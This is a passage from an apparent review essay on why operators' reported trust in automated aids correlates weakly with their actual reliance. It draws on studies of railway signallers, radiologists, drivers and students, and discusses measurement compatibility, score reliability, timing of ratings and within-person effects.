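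However, not all aids used at work are highly accurate. Nearly half of the conflict alerts that Wickens and colleagues examined were false, and only 12 of the 65 radiologists in Del Gaizo and colleagues' study found the number of false alerts acceptable. To apply a laboratory result to a workplace, researchers need to compare the accuracy of the aids used in each, and how often those aids give false alarms and miss events.

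Real consequences can make operators either more or less willing to rely on an aid. Clinicians reported less trust in AI for sicker patients, and a doctor who remains responsible for a diagnosis has good reason to check it. But about a third of the radiologists in Del Gaizo and colleagues' study felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI. Such a radiologist might order another scan or ask a colleague about something the AI marked, even if she is sure the AI is wrong. Participants in experiments don't face this legal risk, though a mistake may lose them a few points or some of their payment.

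New signallers may learn how much to use an automated aid from the people around them. Before choosing their four signalling centres, Balfe and colleagues heard that signallers used the program little at one centre and a great deal at another, though differences in track layout could also explain this. The researchers compared signallers only with others at the same workstation, so they could not measure any effect of local habits.

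Quiet time also depends on colleagues. Signallers spent much of it talking, and those with someone to talk to seem to have talked when they would otherwise have watched the screens. A signaller with a talkative neighbour could therefore look more trusting than one who sat alone. Conversations with the researcher also counted as quiet time, although she had asked the signallers to ignore her.

An alert in a shared control room can also disturb people it does not concern. Allendoerfer and colleagues mention an accident investigation that found someone had muffled the speaker for altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. That person may have thought the warnings were wrong, or just too loud. Everyone else in the room then heard the warnings less clearly, whether or not they trusted them.

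Rules and professional habits limit how far behaviour can vary with trust. During the observations, no signaller left his workstation for three minutes or more, however much he trusted the program. Drivers who use cruise control or lane-keeping systems remain responsible for the car and must supervise it constantly. When all operators have to keep watching, those who trust the aid may look at the screen for as long as those who don't, and differ only in what they are looking for.

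## Why the two kinds of measure disagree

Social psychologists found a similar disagreement long before anyone measured trust in automation. In 1969 Wicker reviewed studies that compared people's attitudes with their behaviour. The correlations were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero, and he doubted that people have stable attitudes that guide what they do. The average correlation of 0.15 between trust and reliance is within the range he found. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes how psychologists later found much stronger correlations, mainly by matching their questions to the behaviour they measured.

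### General questions and specific acts

Ajzen and colleagues describe an act by its action, target, context and time. According to the principle of compatibility, an attitude predicts behaviour well only if the question used to measure it matches the act in all four elements. Suppose a signaller lets the route-setting program, ARS, handle a late freight train at a busy junction this evening. The action is letting the program handle the train, the target is ARS, and the late train at the junction and this evening are the context and time. The statement "I trust ARS" includes only the target. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed earlier research and found strong correlations only where at least the target and the action matched.

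A general attitude is a poor predictor of a single act, partly because people express the same attitude in different ways. One signaller who trusts the program may leave it running during disruption but watch it closely. Another may trust it just as much and hardly look at it on quiet afternoons, but take over when trains run late because he enjoys the work. A researcher who counts interventions will rank the first signaller as more reliant on the program, while one who counts glances at the screen will rank the second as more reliant.

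The best evidence for the principle is a 1995 meta-analysis by Kraus of eight studies that varied how closely the attitude matched the act and kept everything else the same. Attitudes towards the act itself correlated with behaviour at 0.54, and general attitudes towards the object at only 0.13. The second figure is close to Patton's average for trust, but the two may have different causes.

Researchers can also solve the problem from the other side, by keeping the general question and counting many kinds of behaviour. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen asked people about their attitudes to religion and whether they did each of 100 religious things. The attitudes predicted most single behaviours poorly but correlated with the total at 0.61 to 0.71. If an attitude correlates at r with each of k behaviours, and the behaviours correlate with one another at q on average, its correlation with their total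 (with each behaviour on the same scale) is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)q)

With an r of 0.15 and a q of 0.1, the correlation rises to 0.28 for five behaviours and 0.39 for twenty.

Most reliance scores already combine many decisions, but the decisions are all of one kind. Combining a baggage screener's responses to 200 recommendations evens out her lapses of attention, but does not remove the effect of a motive that influences all 200, such as a wish to finish early. To remove that effect, a researcher would have to combine different behaviours, such as how often she accepts advice, how long she spends checking it and whether she switches the aid on when she has the choice.

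The principle is well supported for attitudes in general, but for trust in automation it is only plausible. One hint comes from Wilson and colleagues' study of drone operators, in which the system's accuracy affected operators' answers about whom they would believe when uncertain, but not their overall trust scores. Researchers could test the principle properly by randomly assigning half of a group of signallers to be asked how much they trust the program, and the other half how much they trust it to put late freight trains in the right order at one junction, then recording what both halves do there. If poor matching causes the disagreement, answers to the second question should predict behaviour better.

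Depending on its wording, a specific question can easily measure more than trust. If a researcher asks a signaller whether it is a good idea to leave the program switched on this evening, her answer will also reflect her workload, her own skill and what her manager would think. Her answer will probably predict her behaviour well, but that won't show that trust influences behaviour more than the general question suggested.

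Experience and personal stakes also strengthen the link between attitudes and behaviour. Ajzen and colleagues cite an experiment that compared people's interest in different types of puzzle with how they spent their free time. The correlations were 0.51 and 0.54 for people who had tried the puzzles, but 0.22 and 0.20 for those who had only seen solved examples. In another study, students gave their opinion of a proposed compulsory exam and then had chances to oppose it. Their opinions correlated with single actions at 0.60 to 0.74 among the students the exam would affect most, and at 0.24 to 0.42 among those it would affect least. Participants in automation experiments usually have little experience with the aid and little to lose, so their trust may predict their behaviour less well than a working operator's would. The signallers' results fit this idea, but there were too few signallers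 to confirm it.

### Other causes of reliance

Trust can have a real effect on reliance and still correlate weakly with it, because workload, self-confidence and other factors also affect reliance. Self-confidence, for example, can make the correlation smaller than the effect. Suppose that use of an aid rises by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of trust and falls by 0.5 for each standard deviation of self-confidence. If trust and self-confidence correlate at 0.5, the correlation between trust and use is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.15. These values are invented, but in Patton's third experiment use also correlated more closely with trust minus self-confidence than with trust alone.

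How easy or embarrassing it is to get help can also matter more than trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), Pal, Duddu and colleagues interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared explanations of electrical engineering from people and from AI. Some of the explanations were wrong. At first the students did not know the source of each explanation, but later they saw labels, which were correct in one round and swapped in another.

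The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, which they said tended to make things up and was weak at mathematics. Yet they said they turned to AI more. They worried that a teacher would find them incompetent or a nuisance, whereas they could ask AI at two in the morning without being judged. Pal and colleagues conclude that the students' trust depended on how competent they thought the source was, while their reliance depended on how easily and privately they could ask it.

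The study shows that people can describe such a split in their own behaviour, but with only eight students it cannot show how common the split is. Pal and colleagues did not observe whom the students asked for help. One student also said they could check AI's answers in private, and a student who checks every answer can use AI a great deal without having much confidence in it. A university could test the explanation by letting a random half of its students ask teaching assistants questions anonymously. If these students then asked more questions but trusted the assistants no more than before, fear of judgement must have kept them away.

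Behaviours have different causes, so some should correlate with trust more closely than others. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) reports that drivers' trust was more closely related to how much they monitored than to how quickly they took over or how near they came to a collision. A driver's reflexes affect how quickly she takes over, however much she trusts the car.

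In some jobs, operators have little choice about using an aid, so their behaviour may not match the trust they report. Ajzen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 466 results in which attitudes predicted behaviour less well when the behaviour was difficult or when other people pressed for it. If a rule requires pilots to engage the autopilot, whether they engage it does not depend on their trust at all. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying decisions that operators make freely, or by recording behaviour the rule does not fix, such as how often pilots check the instruments.

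Trust may matter most when operators have little else to guide them. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite research in which trust and reliance were more closely related when combat automation was more complex and situations more novel. This agrees with Lee and See's account of when people need trust. In a simple laboratory task, participants may soon learn when to follow the aid and so need trust less.

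### Noisy scores

Even if trust determined reliance completely, the two scores would not correlate perfectly, because both contain random error. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, define the reliability of a score as the variance between people divided by that variance plus the error variance. The correlation a researcher can expect to observe is then

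observed correlation = true correlation × √(score reliability of the questionnaire × score reliability of the behaviour)

Measurement error makes observed correlations weaker than true ones, an effect psychologists call attenuation. If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85 and the measure of reliance 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.65 times the true one (the square root of the product of the two reliabilities). An observed correlation of 0.15 then implies a true correlation of about 0.23, which is still weak. For a true correlation of 0.5 to appear as 0.15, the behavioural score would need a reliability of about 0.11, so nearly nine-tenths of its variance would be error.

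A behavioural score is noisy when it comes from few decisions. In the table, operators accept an aid's advice 60 per cent of the time on average, and their true acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The questionnaire again has a reliability of 0.85.

| Decisions observed per operator | Score reliability of the acceptance rate | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.5 |
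|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Operators who behave alike are also hard to rank. If the true rates had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the score reliability after 40 decisions would be 0.30 instead of 0.81. Dang and colleagues point out that experimenters often want people to behave alike, because an effect is easier to detect when everyone responds the same way. An experiment that clearly shows that people use a better aid more may therefore be poorly suited to finding out who uses it most.

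Attenuation appears in real data as well as in formulas. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports what happened when researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples of people's data on pairs of tasks. The scores became less reliable, and the average correlation between the tasks fell below its value in the full data.

Research in other areas of psychology suggests that noise is seldom the whole explanation. Dang and colleagues report that questionnaires and behavioural tests of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity correlate at only 0 to 0.20 on average. Some of the behavioural tests give reliable scores and still correlate weakly with the questionnaires, and correcting for noise does not always strengthen the correlation. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* reaches the same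 conclusion about self-control and argues that ratings and tasks measure different aspects of it.

Dang and colleagues suggest that a test of self-control measures how well people do in one unusual situation when they try their best, while people report on a questionnaire how they usually behave. The comparison with trust in an aid is loose, because the questionnaire and the behaviour can both concern the same aid over the same period, which should make the difference smaller.

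Researchers can easily check for noise by comparing each operator's odd-numbered decisions with her even-numbered ones. They can then estimate the score's reliability and correct the correlation with the formula above. This check misses day-to-day changes, such as those Balfe and colleagues saw in the signaller they watched twice, so researchers would ideally observe each operator on several days.

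### Ratings at the wrong time

A single rating after the task can rank operators wrongly if their trust changed during it. Suppose two operators make 40 decisions each and use the aid in proportion to their trust, so that trust of 8 out of 10 means using it 80 per cent of the time. The first trusts the aid at 8 for 30 decisions, sees it fail badly, and trusts it at 3 for the last ten. The second trusts it at 5 throughout. The first operator uses the aid for 27 decisions and the second for 20, but if they rate their trust after the task, the first gives it 3 and the second gives it 5.

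| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating at the end | 3 | 5 |
| Average trust during the task | 6.75 | 5 |
| Share of decisions in which she used the aid | 67.5% | 50% |

The operator who gave the lower final trust rating used the aid more. That operator's average trust during the task was higher, which is consistent with the greater use.

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) gives timing as a possible reason for a disagreement between questionnaires and behaviour. The experimenters led some drivers to trust the automated car too much and others too little. The two groups behaved differently during each scenario, but their questionnaire answers afterwards did not follow the same pattern. The experimenters suggest that the two groups may already have come to trust the car about equally by the time they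 answered.

The groups did differ on two of the scale's questions, one of which was whether the driver trusted the automation in that situation. If trust had evened out by the end of the scenario, the groups should not have differed on that question. Perhaps the other questions were less sensitive to trust.

*Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* describes a similar argument in research on impulsiveness, that a laboratory task captures a few minutes of behaviour while even a questionnaire about recent weeks averages over a much longer period. Measures of trust may have the same mismatch if operators answer questionnaires from their general impression of the aid rather than from how they felt at each decision.

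Collecting trust ratings closer in time to the behaviour has not yet made the two measures agree closely. Hartzler and colleagues compared people's responses with ratings from the same mission and still found a weak association. Yang and colleagues asked participants for a trust rating after every trial and gave them two trust questionnaires at the end. Researchers could use such data to test the timing explanation directly, by calculating whether the latest rating predicts the next decision better than a final questionnaire predicts all 40 decisions. If it doesn't, timing is probably not the main problem.

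### Different people and different days

The correlations that Patton averaged compare one operator with another, so they cannot show whether an operator relies on an aid more when her own trust in it rises. In the invented example below, three operators rate their trust from 1 to 10 on three days, and a log records how much they use the aid.

| Operator | Day 1: trust, use | Day 2: trust, use | Day 3: trust, use | Average: trust, use |
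|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2, 60% | 3, 70% | 4, 80% | 3, 70% |
| Beth | 4, 50% | 5, 60% | 6, 70% | 5, 60% |
| Carol | 6, 40% | 7, 50% | 8, 60% | 7, 50% |

Each woman uses the aid 10 percentage points more for every extra point of trust, so the within-person correlation is 1. But the women who trust the aid more on average use it less, and the correlation between their averages is −1. This could happen if Carol is the best at doing the job by hand and Anna the worst, because Carol would then need the aid least, even though she knows it is good. Pooling all nine pairs would give a correlation of −0.32, which describes neither relationship.

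To separate the two, a researcher can split each trust rating into the operator's average and her deviation from it that day:

use = a + B × (operator's average trust) + W × (today's trust − operator's average trust)

In the example, B is −5 percentage points per point of trust and W is +10. With only one rating per person, nobody can estimate W.

A test can predict changes in one person's real behaviour without predicting differences between people. Dang and colleagues cite a study that repeatedly tested people's self-control during daily life. Changes in a person's score predicted how much that person would snack in the next hour, but people with better scores overall did not snack less than others. For automation, the evidence is only indirect, because the experiments in which trust and reliance rose together mostly report group averages, which do not show that the same individuals changed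 in both.

A positive W would not prove that trust drives reliance either. If the aid breaks down one day, an operator may switch it off because it has stopped working and also report less trust in it. Her reliance and reported trust would then fall together even if her trust had no influence on her decision. Researchers would get stronger evidence by comparing days on which the aid performs equally well.

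### Narrow ranges and biased answers

Trust cannot predict much if everyone trusts the aid about equally. Suppose trust and reliance have a correlation of r among operators with a wide range of opinions, and a researcher studies a group whose trust has only a share u of that standard deviation. If the relationship is a straight line and other causes vary as much as before, the correlation in the narrower group is

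ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Halving the spread of trust reduces a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.16.

Trust ratings do sometimes fall within a narrow range. In the survey for *When To Seek Help* (2024), nobody gave a trust rating of 0, 1 or 2. Participants who trusted the robot more also said they relied on it more, by about 0.63 points for each point of trust, but both were questionnaire answers, and people who tend to give high ratings would do so for both. Behaviour can also have a narrow range. Nearly all the signallers left their program switched on, and the Army aviators' use of automation changed little from run to run.

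Researchers can widen the range of trust in a sample by recruiting some operators who have had good experiences with an aid and others who have had bad experiences with the same aid. Giving operators aids of different quality is not a substitute, because differences between the aids would then account for part of the correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour.

A bias that raises everyone's trust rating equally leaves the correlation with reliance unchanged. The positive bias that Gutzwiller and colleagues found would weaken the correlation only if it is larger for some people than for others, or if it pushes many ratings up against the top of the scale. Fear could weaken it more, because a signaller who thinks his manager will read his answers may report that he trusts the program but keep overruling it.

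Psychologists once hoped to avoid such bias by using disguised questions or bodily signals. According to Ajzen and colleagues, few researchers tested whether these methods predict behaviour better than plain questions do, and those who did found that plain questions worked better. Some of the disguised tests were too unreliable, and many of the bodily signals seemed to measure excitement rather than attitude.

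People may also have attitudes that they cannot report, as Merritt's test of implicit attitudes suggested. But her result concerns people's reported trust in an aid, not their reliance on it, and confidence in such tests has fallen. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings*, reports that the psychologists Corneille and Gawronski now consider self-reports the better measure. Attitudes that people cannot report are therefore a weak explanation for the disagreement. Fear of managers is another possible explanation, and it is easier to test. Researchers could promise a random half of the operators that no one at work will see their answers, use code numbers to match answers to logs, and check whether reported trust predicts reliance better in that half.

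### How much the explanations can account for

Narrow samples and unreliable scores can together make the link between trust and reliance look weaker than it is. Suppose the true correlation is 0.43 among operators with a full range of opinions. If a study covers only half that range, the correlation falls to 0.23, and score reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.5 lower it further to 0.15. The average correlation is therefore compatible with a moderate link. But even a correlation of 0.43 would mean that trust accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in reliance. Unless the measures are far worse than this, other causes must account for most of the differences in reliance between operators.

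The explanation with the most direct evidence from people using automation is that reliance has causes other than trust. Experiments have shown that self-confidence, workload and the chance of gain or loss can affect reliance separately from trust, although the effects of workload are inconsistent. Measurement error must also weaken the correlation between trust scores and reliance somewhat, because no measure is perfect, but few researchers report how reliable their measures of reliance are. There is indirect evidence that the correlation across people differs from the correlation within one person from day to day. Poorly matched measures, bad timing, narrow ranges and biased answers could each matter in a particular study, but researchers have yet to show that fixing any of them makes the correlation much stronger.

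### Is trust only a label?

With so many explanations available, researchers can account for almost any result. If trust scores predict reliance, they can count that as support for the theory, and if not, they can blame noise or timing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) criticised this kind of reasoning in *Human factors and folk models*. Their main example was complacency, which researchers blame when operators fail to check automation. They argued that such explanations replace one label with another instead of breaking the idea into measurable parts, that they can't be falsified, and that people apply them too widely.

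The complaint applies to some uses of the term "trust". If an investigator says that a crew ignored an alarm because they distrusted it, and the only evidence of distrust is that they ignored it, the explanation adds nothing to the facts.

In reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness (an operator's grasp of what is going on). They pointed to a large body of experiments on all three and argued that researchers can measure them. The number of experiments alone does not settle the matter, since a vague idea can inspire a lot of research. Measuring trust separately is a better defence, because it allows predictions about trust to fail. Muir, for example, expected predictability to be the first basis of trust, but experiments did not support this. The correlations Patton collected also gave little support to the assumption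 that reliance can stand in for trust.

Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint still applies to explanations offered only after a disappointing result. A researcher who suspects that noise is weakening the correlation can measure beforehand how reliable the scores are and predict how much the correlation will rise with more decisions. If it doesn't rise, she has to give up that explanation.

Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do. One way to follow this advice is to treat behaviour as demonstrated trust. An operator who leaves an aid in control accepts a real risk, which circling a 6 on a form does not involve. Researchers can also record behaviour without interrupting the work, and accidents depend on what operators do rather than on their ratings. Some of the rival definitions that Lee and See reviewed already treated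 trust as behaviour.

People accept the risks of relying on automation for reasons other than trust. If trust is defined as reliance, a pilot who engages the autopilot because the rules require it counts as trusting it, and so does a student who asks an AI for help at two in the morning while calling it terrible at maths. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) warns that a researcher who measures reliance without enough care may be measuring only reliance, and that an act is evidence of trust only in light of the whole situation. Defining trust as reliance also prevents it from explaining reliance, because the two words then mean the same thing.

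Someone who only wants to forecast how much signallers will use their program next month could probably do well with last month's log, without considering trust. Asking about trust becomes necessary if the program is new and has no log, or if the railway is about to change the rules. For example, a log from when use was mandatory would not show who would switch the program off once they were free to.
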